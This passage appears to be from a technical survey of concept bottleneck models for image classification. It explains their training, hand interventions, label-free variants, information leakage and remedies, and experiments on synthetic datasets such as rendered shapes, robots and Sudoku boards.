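Ordinary training doesn't require a network to represent the concepts people later ask about, so searching its activations for them may turn up little of use. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) makes this search unnecessary because it predicts the class only from a layer of named concepts, whose values a user can read and change.

### The two parts and their training

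Koh and colleagues write the model as $f(g(x))$, where the letters have different meanings from those in the previous section. Here $g$ turns an image $x$ into $k$ concept values, and $f$ turns these values into class scores. Almost any image classifier can become a CBM if its developers resize one layer to $k$ units and train each unit to match one concept. The training images need labels for every concept as well as for the class. A concept loss $L_C$ measures how far the predicted concepts are from their labels, and a task loss $L_Y$ does the same for the class. There are three ways to train the model:

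- *Independent*: $g$ learns from the concept loss, while $f$ learns to predict the class from the true concept labels. Only after training does $f$ receive predicted concepts.
- *Sequential*: $g$ learns first, in the same way, and $f$ then learns from the predictions of the finished $g$.
- *Joint*: both parts learn together by minimising a weighted sum of the two losses over all images $i$ and concepts $j$,
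$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

$\lambda$ sets how much weight the concepts get in training. At $\lambda = 0$ the model is an ordinary network, and a very large $\lambda$ amounts to sequential training.

Koh and colleagues tried all three on knee x-rays and on the CUB birds. The knee models predicted an arthritis grade from 0 to 3 using ten concepts, such as bone spurs, and the bird models predicted one of 200 species using 112 concepts. The bird concepts are class-level labels, since every image of a species received the concepts that most images of that species had. In the table, the knee error is the root mean square difference between the predicted and true grades. The ordinary network has no concept layer, so its concept error comes from linear classifiers on its activations, as in TCAV.

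| Training | Wrong species | Wrong bird concepts | Knee error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% | 0.441 |

The bottleneck did not make predictions worse on the knee images, which radiologists grade using these same concepts. On the bird images, it lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

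With 112 concepts, a concept error of 3% can also leave many photographs with at least one wrong prediction. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, replicated the bird models and counted how often all 112 predictions were right. After independent training, they were all right for 48% of the photographs. After joint training with $\lambda = 0.01$, the value used for the joint bird results in the table, they were all right for 0.1%, although the model still predicted the right species for 82%.

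### Correcting a concept by hand

Since the class depends only on the concept values, a person who notices a wrong value can replace it and let $f$ compute the class again. This is called an intervention. Suppose a CBM has to tell a Northern Flicker from a Downy Woodpecker, a smaller bird with a white back and a plain belly. Its $f$ is a linear layer, so each class score is a weighted sum of the concept values. For a photograph of a flicker with its belly in shadow, the numbers might be these:

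| Concept | Predicted value | Weight for flicker | Weight for downy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotted belly | 0.2 | 3 | −2 |
| Red mark on the head | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| White back | 0.3 | −2 | 3 |

The flicker score is 0.6 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.9 and the downy score is −0.4 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.4, so the model predicts the wrong bird. A birdwatcher who can see the spots sets "spotted belly" to 1. The scores become 3.3 and −0.2, and the prediction changes to Northern Flicker. Raising "red mark" to 1 instead would have added 0.1 to both scores and left the prediction unchanged.

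Koh and colleagues simulated such a person by copying in the true labels. Correcting two concepts per x-ray reduced the knee error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On the birds, they corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and had to correct several of these groups to get a large gain. They describe the bird results as optimistic because the simulated expert never makes a mistake and all birds of a species share the same labels.

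Interventions helped most after independent training, in which $f$ learns from true concept values like those a person supplies. In a joint model that put little weight on the concepts, correcting the knee concepts made the predicted grade slightly less accurate. On the knee task, corrections also helped less when $f$ was a linear layer than when it was a small network, although the two were about equally accurate beforehand. Koh and colleagues could not explain this difference.

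### Bottlenecks that need fewer concept labels

Labelling a collection in the style of CUB means answering more than a hundred questions about every photograph, and most collections have no such labels. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start from a trained network instead and leave its backbone unchanged. They compute a CAV $v_j$ for each concept from 50 images with the concept and 50 without, which may come from a different collection. The concept's value for a new image is the projection of the image's features $h(x)$ onto the CAV:

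$$\hat c_j = \frac{h(x) \cdot v_j}{\lVert v_j \rVert^2}$$

That leaves only a small interpretable classifier to train, usually a linear layer with mostly zero weights. On CUB, an ordinary CBM needed about 20 times as many annotations to reach similar accuracy.

Text can replace the labelled images if the backbone belongs to CLIP, a model that maps pictures and phrases into a shared space. The vector for stripes is then CLIP's encoding of the word "stripes". Yuksekgonul and colleagues took the words from ConceptNet, a database of everyday relations such as "a cat has whiskers". They warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialised concepts, such as the blue-whitish veil that dermatologists look for in a mole.

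How much accuracy is lost in the conversion depends on the concepts. With eight dermatological concepts, the AUC for separating malignant from benign skin lesions fell only from 0.963 to 0.947. The AUC is the probability that a malignant lesion scores higher than a benign one. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0% with 170 concepts from labelled images and to 60.0% with 527 concepts from text.

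The label-free CBM of Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, works with any backbone and does not need a person to list the concepts. It proceeds as follows:

1. The language model GPT-3 lists the important features of each class, the things commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to.
2. Filters remove long phrases, near-duplicates, concepts too close to a class name and concepts that CLIP does not find in the training images.
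3. CLIP scores every training image for every remaining concept.
4. A linear layer on top of the backbone learns to reproduce these scores. For each concept, training maximises the cosine similarity between the layer's outputs $q$ and CLIP's scores $p$ over all images, after standardising both and raising them to the third power, which gives more weight to images where the concept is strong. Concepts with a similarity below 0.45 on new images drop out.
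5. A sparse final layer learns to predict the class, with 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class.

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the model reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the original network. In such a model, "spotted belly" means whatever CLIP scores highly for those words, so the concept's quality depends on CLIP's labels. The question about things seen around a class also adds concepts that describe parts of the scene, though for the birds Oikarinen and colleagues asked only about features.

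Oikarinen and colleagues report 74.3% accuracy on CUB for their label-free model, compared with 59.6% for the post-hoc CBM. Most of this gap comes from the different baselines. Both papers describe the same pretrained bird network, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured its accuracy at 61.2% and Oikarinen and colleagues at 76.7%. Each method lost 2.4 points relative to its own baseline. The label-free model's advantage on CUB is that it doesn't need the human concept labels.

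Part-prototype networks, of which ProtoPNet is the best known, use concepts that have no names. They store several vectors, called prototypes, for each class and compare each prototype with the activations at every position in a new image. They keep the highest similarity for each prototype and compute the class scores as a weighted sum of these similarities. During training, the method replaces each prototype with the activations of the most similar patch in a training image, so a user can look at that patch to see what the prototype stands for. The explanation has the form "this part of the bird looks like that patch of a known flicker". Like a saliency map, however, the patch does not show whether the network responded to colour or shape. Users also cannot check an unnamed concept against a label or correct it by saying that it is absent.

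| Model | Source of the concepts | Concept labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| CBM | Experts or an annotated collection | Every concept for every training image |
| Post-hoc CBM with CAVs | An annotated collection | About 100 images per concept, from any collection |
| Post-hoc CBM with text | ConceptNet | None, but the backbone must be CLIP's |
| Label-free CBM | GPT-3 | None; CLIP supplies the scores |
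| Part-prototype network | Patches of training images | None |

### How a concept value can carry the class

A bottleneck limits $f$ to $k$ numbers, but a number between 0 and 1 can hold more information than a yes-or-no answer. Havasi and colleagues give the example of a model that must tell cats from dogs using the concepts "fur" and "tail". Both animals have both, so the true concepts don't distinguish them. But if $g$ gives slightly different probabilities for cats and dogs, $f$ could still tell them apart, for example by computing 20 × (fur − tail) and answering "cat" if the result is positive.

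| Image | Fur | Tail | 20 × (fur − tail) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1 | Cat |
| Dog | 0.90 | 0.95 | −1 | Dog |
| Dog, after a person sets fur to 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | Cat |
| Dog, after a person sets both to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Undecided |

Every concept prediction rounds to the correct value and every animal gets the right class, but "dog, because it has fur and a tail" doesn't explain the prediction, because the classifier is using information about the class that has leaked into the decimals. If someone confirms that the dog has fur, the new value overwrites that information and the prediction changes to cat.

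Joint training tends to produce such codes because they lower the task loss by more than they raise the concept loss. With the usual logarithmic loss, predicting 0.95 and 0.90 instead of 0.95 twice raises the concept loss by 0.05, but the probability of the right class can rise from 0.5 to 0.73, which lowers the task loss by 0.38.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines leakage formally using mutual information $I(A;B)$, the amount by which knowing $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $B$. Task leakage occurs if $I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$, meaning that the predicted value of concept $i$ reveals more about the class $Y$ than its true value does. In the example with equally many cats and dogs, the true value of "fur" reveals 0 bits and the predicted value reveals 1 bit. Inter-concept leakage occurs if a concept's predicted value reveals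 more about another concept than its true value does.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage can occur even when $g$ never receives the class labels. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and every 5, and trained $g$ on the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then trained $f$ to tell odd digits from even ones using only the outputs of $g$. Neither concept was true of any image, so without leakage, $f$ would have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

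This happens because a predicted probability depends on how far the image lies from the boundary for that concept, so it varies from image to image even when the answer is always no. The output for "is a 4" correlated strongly (−0.72) with the main direction in which the digit images vary, and position along that direction alone could distinguish odd from even with 86% accuracy.

Meaningless concepts also leak information. Mahinpei and colleagues defined each concept by which side of a random hyperplane in pixel space an image falls on. With 100 such concepts, a sequential model correctly classified 92% of digits as odd or even. A model that used the true yes-or-no values of the same concepts still reached 78%. A bottleneck model's high accuracy therefore does not prove that its concepts are relevant to the task.

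On the theoretical side, *Concept Flow Models* (2026) states that if a linear layer can separate the classes using the image features, random concept vectors preserve this separability with high probability once their number is proportional to the number of features. The label-free CBM for ImageNet has 4,505 concepts and a backbone with 2,048 features, so its concept layer could pass on nearly all the information in the features, whatever the concepts were called. Its sparse final layer makes this harder to exploit, but the 72% accuracy alone is not evidence that the concept names are right.

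Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the class depended on three independent yes-or-no concepts and was positive if at least two were true. A joint CBM learned only two of the three. If those two agree, they determine the class, and if they disagree, it depends on the missing one. Their true values therefore allow at most 75% accuracy and an AUC of 0.875, but the CBM achieved more than 90% accuracy and an AUC of 0.999. Each of its two concept values also predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 would be chance.

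### Hard values, independent training and side channels

The most direct remedy is to give $f$ only zeros and ones. In the hard CBMs of Havasi and colleagues, $f$ learns from the true concept labels. For a new image, the model draws 200 sets of yes-or-no concepts according to the predicted probabilities, runs $f$ on each and averages the results. In the cat and dog example, $f$ would have learned only from "fur and tail" and could not have picked up the code.

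A hard CBM has a weakness of its own, which is that it predicts every concept separately. It may therefore draw an animal with both fur and scales. Havasi and colleagues also built an autoregressive version, which predicts the concepts one after another and uses the earlier answers for the later ones. These are their results on CUB:

| Model | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
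| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

Corrections improved the hard models but made the soft sequential and joint models worse. Havasi and colleagues also blame leakage for the soft models' low concept accuracy. The table does not support this for the independent soft model, because its $g$ learned from the concept labels alone, as the hard model's did. A more likely reason is that the soft bird models trained for 60 rounds and the hard one for 150. On the other task, hospital records, soft and hard models trained for the same number of rounds, and both got all concepts right in 38.7% of cases. The hard bird models also had a larger $f$, which may explain some of their accuracy on species.

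Independent training keeps the soft values, but $f$ cannot learn any code because it is trained on true concept labels. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that this may be the only regime that meets the aims of a CBM. In the table, the independent model's species accuracy is about ten points lower than that of the best joint model.

The loss of accuracy grows when important concepts are missing. The usual remedy is a side channel, an extra path from the image to the class that carries information the concepts leave out. Koh and colleagues had suggested this but warned that the extra path may also carry information about the named concepts, so changing one of them no longer has a clean effect. The post-hoc CBM has an optional side channel, a second linear layer that works directly on the backbone's features and is trained after the concept part is fixed. It raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from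 52.0% to 68.0%, close to the original 70.1%. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes the drawback as reduced faithfulness to the bottleneck, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that the extra layer may dominate when the concepts are insufficient.

Havasi and colleagues restricted their side channel to yes-or-no values too, 100 of them for the birds. With it, hard models trained on only some of the concepts matched the accuracy of joint soft models, and corrections still worked. Comparing predictions with and without the channel also gives a measure of how complete the concepts are:

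$$\frac{I(Y; C)}{I(Y; C, X)}$$

This is the information that the concepts $C$ provide about the class, divided by the information that $C$ and the image $X$ provide together. A value of 1 means that the image adds no information about the class beyond what the concepts provide.

### Leakage when concepts are missing

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) makes leakage easier to measure by defining it as the accuracy a model achieves beyond the best possible accuracy with the true concepts. The CBM with the missing third concept reaches more than 90%, while the true concepts allow at most 75%, so its leakage is more than 15 percentage points. The definition exempts side channels, which can legitimately raise accuracy above this limit.

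*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a leakage score, which measures how much more information the predicted concepts contain about the class than the true concepts do, averaged over the concepts. A standard CBM scored 0.052, and a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector instead of a number, scored 0.098. These figures come from a single training run, but they fit the argument in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) that richer representations leak more. An architecture called ECBM scored only 0.002 because it predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts, so a low leakage score does not guarantee that the concepts affect the decision.

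Researchers can also reduce leakage during training. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a penalty that cut measured task leakage by 30%, from 0.208 to 0.145.

Espinosa Zarlenga questions whether removing leakage should be the aim, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and a model with an incomplete list cannot be accurate without leakage. He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. *Sufficiency* requires the model's additional values to contain everything the image reveals about the class beyond the concepts. *Localisation* requires the information about each named concept to be in the part that an intervention changes. To encourage both, he adds a loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$ to training, which is the task loss after replacing all predicted concepts with their true values.

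Espinosa Zarlenga's main test used CUB with only 22 concepts. An independent CBM named the right species for 47.6% of the photographs. A hybrid model with the same 22 concepts, 500 free units and a strong weight on $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$ reached 73.3%, predicted the concepts about equally well and responded well to corrections. He then compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. The two models shared 4.3 of the five on average, about as many as two independent CBMs with different random starts (4.5). When the hybrid was trained without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$, they shared 2.0.

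He concludes that there is little reason to call the hybrid less interpretable. The overlap shows that the hybrid gives its named concepts about the same importance as the independent model does. But 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones, and the 26 additional points of accuracy must come largely from information that the 22 concepts do not contain. So for many photographs, a list of the named concepts omits information that decided the predicted species. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial and replies that any model with an incomplete list of concepts has this limitation.

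Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, object that his conditions do not make corrections safe. They define the harm of correcting a set of concepts $S$ as

$$\eta(S) = \mathcal{R}_S - \mathcal{R}_\varnothing$$

where $\mathcal{R}_S$ is the average task loss after the correction and $\mathcal{R}_\varnothing$ the loss before it. They then prove that this harm can be arbitrarily large even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency almost exactly. The reason is that a correction changes the concept but leaves the side channel as it was, and $f$ may handle the new combination badly. The proof uses squared error, which has no upper limit, so "arbitrarily large" does not carry over to the error rate of a classifier.

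$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$ only covers the case in which a person has corrected every concept. In practice, people faced with hundreds of concepts will correct a few and stop. In the experiments of Verghese and colleagues, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}}$ reduced the harm after a full correction but did not reliably prevent it after a partial one. Adding a penalty for each successive correction that raises the task loss made harmful partial corrections substantially rarer and milder, while concept and class accuracy stayed about the same.

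## Experiments on rendered shapes

Disputes about leakage and missing concepts are hard to settle with photographs, because nobody has a full list of the concepts that determine a bird's species. If a program draws the images, the experimenter chooses the concepts and writes the rule that assigns a class based on them. Researchers have done this with flat coloured shapes, 3D objects, playing cards, cartoon robots and Sudoku boards.

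### What a drawing program provides

A drawing program can label every concept without mistakes and output a mask, which marks the exact pixels that an object covers. The experimenter also controls how often concepts occur together. For example, colour and shape can be independent, or nine in ten triangles can be red.

This control lets researchers draw images that would refute a wrong explanation. *Kandinsky Patterns* (Müller and Holzinger, 2019) uses pictures of a few circles, squares and triangles in red, blue or yellow, and defines a class by a statement that is true or false of each picture. One statement requires two pairs of objects, each pair sharing a shape, with equal colours in one pair and different colours in the other. Suppose someone explains a classifier for this class by "two pairs with the same shape". The program can draw two such pairs with the wrong colours, and if the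 classifier rejects these pictures, it must be using more than the explanation mentions. An explanation can also be too narrow, such as "two triangles of different colours and two circles of the same colour". The program can then draw pictures with squares that satisfy the true rule.

Failure on rendered shapes casts doubt on a method, because finding a red triangle on a white background should be easier than finding the red mark on a flicker's head. Success is weaker evidence that the method will work on photographs, because rendered images usually have plain backgrounds and objects that rarely overlap. A shape is also either a triangle or not, while a bird's belly can be more or less spotted. Finally, the experimenter knows that the list of concepts is complete, which nobody knows for photographs.

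### The completeness score

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, wanted to measure whether a set of discovered concepts is enough to account for a network's predictions. Let $h(x)$ again stand for the activations at a chosen layer and $g_k$ for the rest of the network up to the score of class $k$. Each concept is a direction in the activations. The score takes three steps:

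1. At every position in the image, compute the dot product of the activations with each concept direction, set small values to zero and scale the result to length 1. Together these numbers are the concept scores $v(x)$.
2. Train a small network $r$ to turn $v(x)$ back into activations.
3. Run the rest of the original network on the rebuilt activations and measure its accuracy.

The completeness of the concepts is

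$$\eta = \frac{\sup_r P\big[y = \arg\max_k g_k(r(v(x)))\big] - a_0}{P\big[y = \arg\max_k g_k(h(x))\big] - a_0}$$

where $y$ is the true class and $a_0$ is the accuracy of random guessing. If the network is right 90% of the time, the rebuilt version 80% and a guesser 50%, the completeness is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75.

A concept can be essential but useless without the others. Suppose a network outputs "yes" if an odd number of $m$ independent features are present. Knowing all but one of the features leaves the output a guess, so any $m-1$ of the concepts have a completeness of 0, while all $m$ together have 1. Yeh and colleagues divide the completeness score among the concepts using the Shapley value from game theory. A concept's importance is the average increase in completeness when it is added to the set, taken over all possible orders of adding the concepts. With two features, the first one added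 contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, so each gets an importance of 0.5.

The discovery method searches for directions with high completeness. To help people make sense of the directions, it also keeps each one close to the image patches that resemble it most and different from the others.

The completeness score compares accuracies, so the rebuilt version could match the original network's accuracy while making its mistakes on different images. The trained network $r$ may also account for much of the score, which would explain why random directions did so well with a surrogate of this type in Kumar and Ahuja's test. A high score therefore needs support from a comparison with the true concepts, and Yeh and colleagues created their own images for this comparison.

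### Recovering five relevant shapes out of fifteen

Each image contains up to 15 different shapes, and each shape is present with a probability of one half. The program picks one of seven colours for every shape and places the shapes at random without overlap. The network has to predict 15 yes-or-no labels, which depend on which of shapes 1 to 5 are present and not on colour, position or the other ten shapes. For example, one label is "yes" if shape 2 or shape 5 is present, and another is "yes" if exactly one of shapes 2 and 3 is present.

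A method passes the test if its concept directions correspond to the five relevant shapes. For direction $c_k$ and shape $v$, the matching score is

$$\mathrm{Match}(c_k, z_v) = P\Big[\mathbb{1}\big[\max_t\, c_k \cdot h_t(x) > e\big] = z_v\Big]$$

where $h_t(x)$ is the activations at position $t$, $e$ is a cut-off, and $z_v$ is 1 if the image contains the shape and 0 otherwise. This is the accuracy of a detector that reports the shape whenever some part of the image points strongly enough in the concept's direction. Guessing gives 0.5. The alignment score is the average over the five shapes, using the best direction for each.

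Yeh and colleagues also asked 20 graduate students to identify the concepts. For each direction, a student saw the ten nearest image patches and chose the shape that the patches most clearly shared. Every method supplied five directions, and eight students judged each method. The baselines were k-means, which groups patches with similar activations, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which activations vary most, and two versions of ACE. One version of ACE cuts images into square patches, and the other cuts along visible outlines.

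| Method | Relevant shapes found by students (of 5) | Answers that agreed with the majority (of 5) | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, patches | 3.0 | 4.6 | 0.741 |
| ACE, outlines | 2.75 | 4.75 | not computed |
| K-means | 3.75 | 4.75 | 0.864 |
| PCA | 3.9 | 4.4 | 0.876 |
| Yeh and colleagues | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.98 |

The agreement column shows that people can agree about a method's concepts even when the method misses relevant ones. The students agreed almost perfectly about ACE's concepts, although ACE had missed two of the five relevant shapes and returned the same shape more than once. One of k-means' directions showed a shape unrelated to the labels. Photographs come with no list of relevant concepts, so a test on them would have measured only agreement, and ACE would have appeared to work well.

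The comparison favours the new method in some respects. K-means and PCA do not use the class labels, so neither is designed to pick relevant shapes over noise. Both still found more than the 1.7 relevant shapes expected on average from five random picks, probably because the network represents the relevant shapes more strongly. Yeh and colleagues also set every method to find five concepts, the correct number. ACE does use label information, since it ranks its clusters by TCAV score. Yeh and colleagues suspect that it misses concepts whose effect on the label depends on other concepts, because TCAV measures only the effect of a small step in one direction.

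Yeh and colleagues changed some of the settings when they moved on to photographs of 50 kinds of animal. They increased the strength of the terms that keep concepts interpretable 100-fold, because a deeper network was harder to optimise. They also asked for 70 concepts, of which 53 remained after they removed duplicates. One of these showed grass and ranked as important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats, which is plausible, but they had no matching score to test it with. The success on shapes shows that the procedure can work, but not whether it still works with the settings needed for photographs.

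### Slots that cover several shapes

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification*, recreated these images, with 18,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. Their model, BotCL, is a concept bottleneck that learns its own concepts, without names or concept labels. It has a fixed number $k$ of concept slots, each of which holds a learned vector. To classify an image, the model compares a slot's vector with the activations at every position, which gives an attention map $a$ with values between 0 and 1. It then condenses the map into a single value for the concept:

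$$t = \tanh\Big(\sum_m a_m\Big)$$

The value is close to 0 if the attention is low everywhere and close to 1 if the concept is clearly present. The class scores are weighted sums of the $k$ values. Training pushes images of the same class towards similar concept values. It also makes each slot respond to similar features across images, and different slots respond to different features.

The program records where every shape is, so Wang and colleagues could test whether concepts match the locations of shapes as well as their presence. Among the images where a concept is active, its coverage of a shape is the share in which the area with attention above 0.9 overlaps the shape. They paired concepts with the five relevant shapes to maximise total coverage. In the table, "coverage" summarises how well the paired concepts cover their shapes, and "purity" measures how little they cover other shapes.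 Wang and colleagues call this coverage summary "completeness", but it is unrelated to the completeness score above.

| Method | Concepts | Coverage | Purity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 5 | 0.662 | 0.274 | none |
| K-means | 5 | 0.630 | 0.724 | 0.652 |
| BotCL | 5 | 0.618 | 0.453 | 0.835 |
| ACE | 15 | 0.614 | 0.221 | none |
| K-means | 15 | 0.816 | 0.978 | 0.747 |
| BotCL | 15 | 0.925 | 0.744 | 0.998 |

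With 15 slots, BotCL classified the images almost perfectly, but one concept usually covered several shapes. A user who concludes from the attention map that the model detected a cross would often be wrong, since the same slot also responds to other shapes. With five slots, the same as the number of relevant shapes, both accuracy and purity were much lower.

The final layer may explain why the concepts are mixed. It computes a weighted sum, which cannot express "exactly one of shapes 2 and 3 is present" if each concept responds to only one shape, and can be right for at most three of the four combinations. Three of the 15 labels in the original dataset have this form, so if Wang and colleagues kept the original rules, a model with pure concepts could not have exceeded an average accuracy of 95%. BotCL's 99.8% would then have required concepts that mix shapes. If this explanation is right,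 a more flexible final layer might have allowed purer concepts. Part of the impurity may also come from the measure, which counts any overlap, including attention that spills onto a neighbouring shape.

Wang and colleagues could not repeat this measurement on bird photographs, so they showed people the attention maps and let them choose a phrase describing what the maps had in common. People chose a phrase rather than "none of them" in 87% of answers, compared with 95% for concepts that the researchers had marked by hand. The bird concepts may be purer than the shape concepts, but the study cannot establish this, because people may also find a phrase for a slot that responds to several things.

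### Tying concepts to classes

Concepts and classes are independent in some tasks and almost inseparable in others, such as telling related birds apart by their markings. Opsahl and Antun (2024), in *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, present ConceptShapes, a family of datasets with a setting that controls how closely concepts and classes are related. Each image shows two shapes, and the pair is its class, for instance "triangle and rectangle". The concepts are other visual properties, such as large shapes, thick outlines, blue or yellow filling, and stripes. The background is black in sets with five concepts. In sets with nine, it is divided into two halves whose colours and stripes are the additional concepts, so the labels still describe it fully.

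Every class has a list of typical concepts. The program includes each typical concept in an image with probability $s$ and every other concept with probability $1-s$. At $s = 0.5$, the concepts are independent of the class. At $s = 1$, all images of a class have the same concepts, as in the class-level labels for CUB.

Opsahl and Antun compared an ordinary network, a concept bottleneck model (CBM) and several hybrids, which have a side channel that bypasses the concepts. At $s = 0.5$, where the concepts are useless, the hybrids were no less accurate than the ordinary network. All the models became more accurate as $s$ rose. The ordinary network never receives concept labels, so its gain must come from the images. When colour and outline correlate with the class, a network can use them in addition to the shapes.

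A high $s$ also allows a concept detector to score well without detecting the concepts. Suppose a detector recognises the two shapes and outputs the typical concepts for that class, ignoring colours and outlines. At $s = 0.98$ it would be right 98% of the time for each concept, and right about all nine concepts in 83% of the images ($0.98^9$). At $s = 0.5$ it would do no better than guessing. Opsahl and Antun conclude from tests at $s = 0.98$ that their models learned the concepts properly, but these tests cannot rule out detectors that rely on the shapes. For other values of $s$ they report only class accuracy. Training at a high $s$ and testing at $s = 0.5$ would show whether the detectors rely on the shapes, and the program could produce the images in minutes.

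Opsahl and Antun contrast this success with CUB, where about half of the photographs had 15 or more wrong concept predictions out of 112, and they attribute the errors to ambiguous bird labels. However, Koh and colleagues' CBMs got only about 3% of the same concepts wrong, or three to four per photograph. The small, frozen backbone that Opsahl and Antun used for the birds is a more likely cause than the labels.

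Their most direct test of whether concept predictions explain the class uses images altered so slightly that they look the same. An algorithm adjusts the pixels until the CBM's class changes while its yes-or-no answer for every concept stays the same. It succeeded for 35.5% of the images with ten classes and five concepts, 26.6% with 21 classes and nine concepts, and 57.4% of the CUB photographs. The explanation did not change in these cases, so the class depended on the exact values of the concepts, which is the mechanism behind leakage. A model that rounds its concept values before predicting the class would be immune to this attack.

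### Robots with missing concepts

Experiments on a fixed dataset cannot easily separate a model's faults from those of its labels. *Measuring What Matters* reports that 72 of 123 papers on concept-based models since 2020 used CUB, and lists noisy, missing and subjective labels among the dataset's problems. It offers two image generators as an alternative, one tied to helping an expert decide and the other to automating routine checks.

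The first generator draws robots of two invented types, Glorps and Drents. There are 7,680 different robots, which the program can also describe in text or in tables. The user can change the rule for the type, how often each robot appears, how finely the concepts divide a part, who supplies the labels, how many are missing and who corrects the model's predictions. In the main experiment, a robot's score was the sum of these points, minus 16.5:

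| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Closed mouth, round body, round head, antennae, triangular ears | 6 each |
| Pointy feet | 8 |
| Knees | −3 |
| Elbows | −2 |

A robot with a positive score is almost always a Glorp. For example, a robot whose only listed features are a closed mouth, a round body and a round head scores 18 − 16.5 = 1.5, so it is a Glorp. Adding knees would lower the score to −1.5 and make the robot a Drent. The images were only 32 pixels wide, and the detector for knees did no better than chance.

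The researchers trained models with two lists of concepts. The complete list had the features above except elbows. The incomplete list simulated what annotators would write if they had seen only the training images, which contained six of the ten kinds of feet. It replaced "pointy feet" with a separate concept for each of these six kinds. The test images contained all ten, so for 40% of the test robots, all the foot concepts were false and didn't indicate whether the feet were pointy. The table gives the accuracy before any correction and after the researchers supplied all the true concept labels for the robots selected for correction. An ordinary network without concepts reached 88% accuracy.

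| Model | Complete list: before | After | Incomplete list: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 84.5% | 92.0% | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| Concept embedding model | 84.2% | 89.2% | 85.8% | 87.6% |
| ProbCBM | 86.8% | 90.2% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| ECBM | 87.3% | 91.0% | 74.0% | 84.3% |

Corrections raised the CBM's accuracy above the ordinary network's when the concept list was complete, but left it about two points below when the list was incomplete. The generator allowed the researchers to look for the cause by examining the robots with unfamiliar feet separately. With the incomplete list, the corrected CBM classified 77% of these robots and 92% of the others correctly, compared with 91% and 93% with the complete list. The shortfall therefore comes from the incomplete list, which corrections cannot fix.

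The other three models can pass on information beyond the named concepts and might have made up for the missing one. None of them did, and each failed for its own reason:

- The concept embedding model did encode the shape of unfamiliar feet. A linear classifier trained on its vectors for such robots told pointy from flat 99% of the time. But a classifier trained on familiar feet reached only 30% to 90% on the unfamiliar ones, depending on the training run, so the model's own final layer, which had also learned from familiar feet, could make little use of the information.
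- ProbCBM, which represents a concept by a probability distribution, replaces a corrected concept with a learned vector for "present" or "absent". For a concept that the detector cannot recognise, such as knees, the two vectors were nearly identical, so a correction changed almost nothing.
- ECBM uses the same image features for concepts and classes. It was eight points more accurate before corrections when the researchers retrained it without the concepts, so learning an incomplete list had made its features worse.

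The evidence on the concept embedding model and ECBM comes from only four training runs, but an experiment on CUB could not provide as much, because nobody knows which concepts CUB lacks.

The robot experiments also show that a corrector's average accuracy can be a misleading measure of how much its corrections help. A simulated expert and a language model each answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly. Across the two lists of concepts, however, the expert achieved 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections brought to the CBM, and the language model 11%. The expert's mistakes were spread evenly over the concepts, while the language model was at chance on knees, the concept that most often needed correction. When the researchers exchanged only the answers about knees, the language model's corrections improved the CBM more than the expert's.

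Restricting the sign of a weight in the final layer, which people sometimes do to match what experts believe, had a similar effect. The researchers forbade a negative weight for knees, although the true weight is negative, and training set it to zero. This made the CBM more accurate before corrections, because it no longer relied on an unreliable knee detector. But correcting every concept then raised accuracy by only one or two points instead of about eight. Someone who checked only the accuracy before corrections would have kept the restriction.

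### Sudoku boards and small errors that add up

The second generator draws completed Sudoku boards with printed and handwritten digits. Each of the 27 concepts is true if its row, column or block contains every digit once, and a board is valid only if all 27 are true. The model can leave a board unclassified, and the researchers set its threshold to reach 99% accuracy on the boards it classifies. A person can then check some concepts on the remaining boards. The work saved is the share of boards the model classifies minus the average share of concepts that a person has to check.

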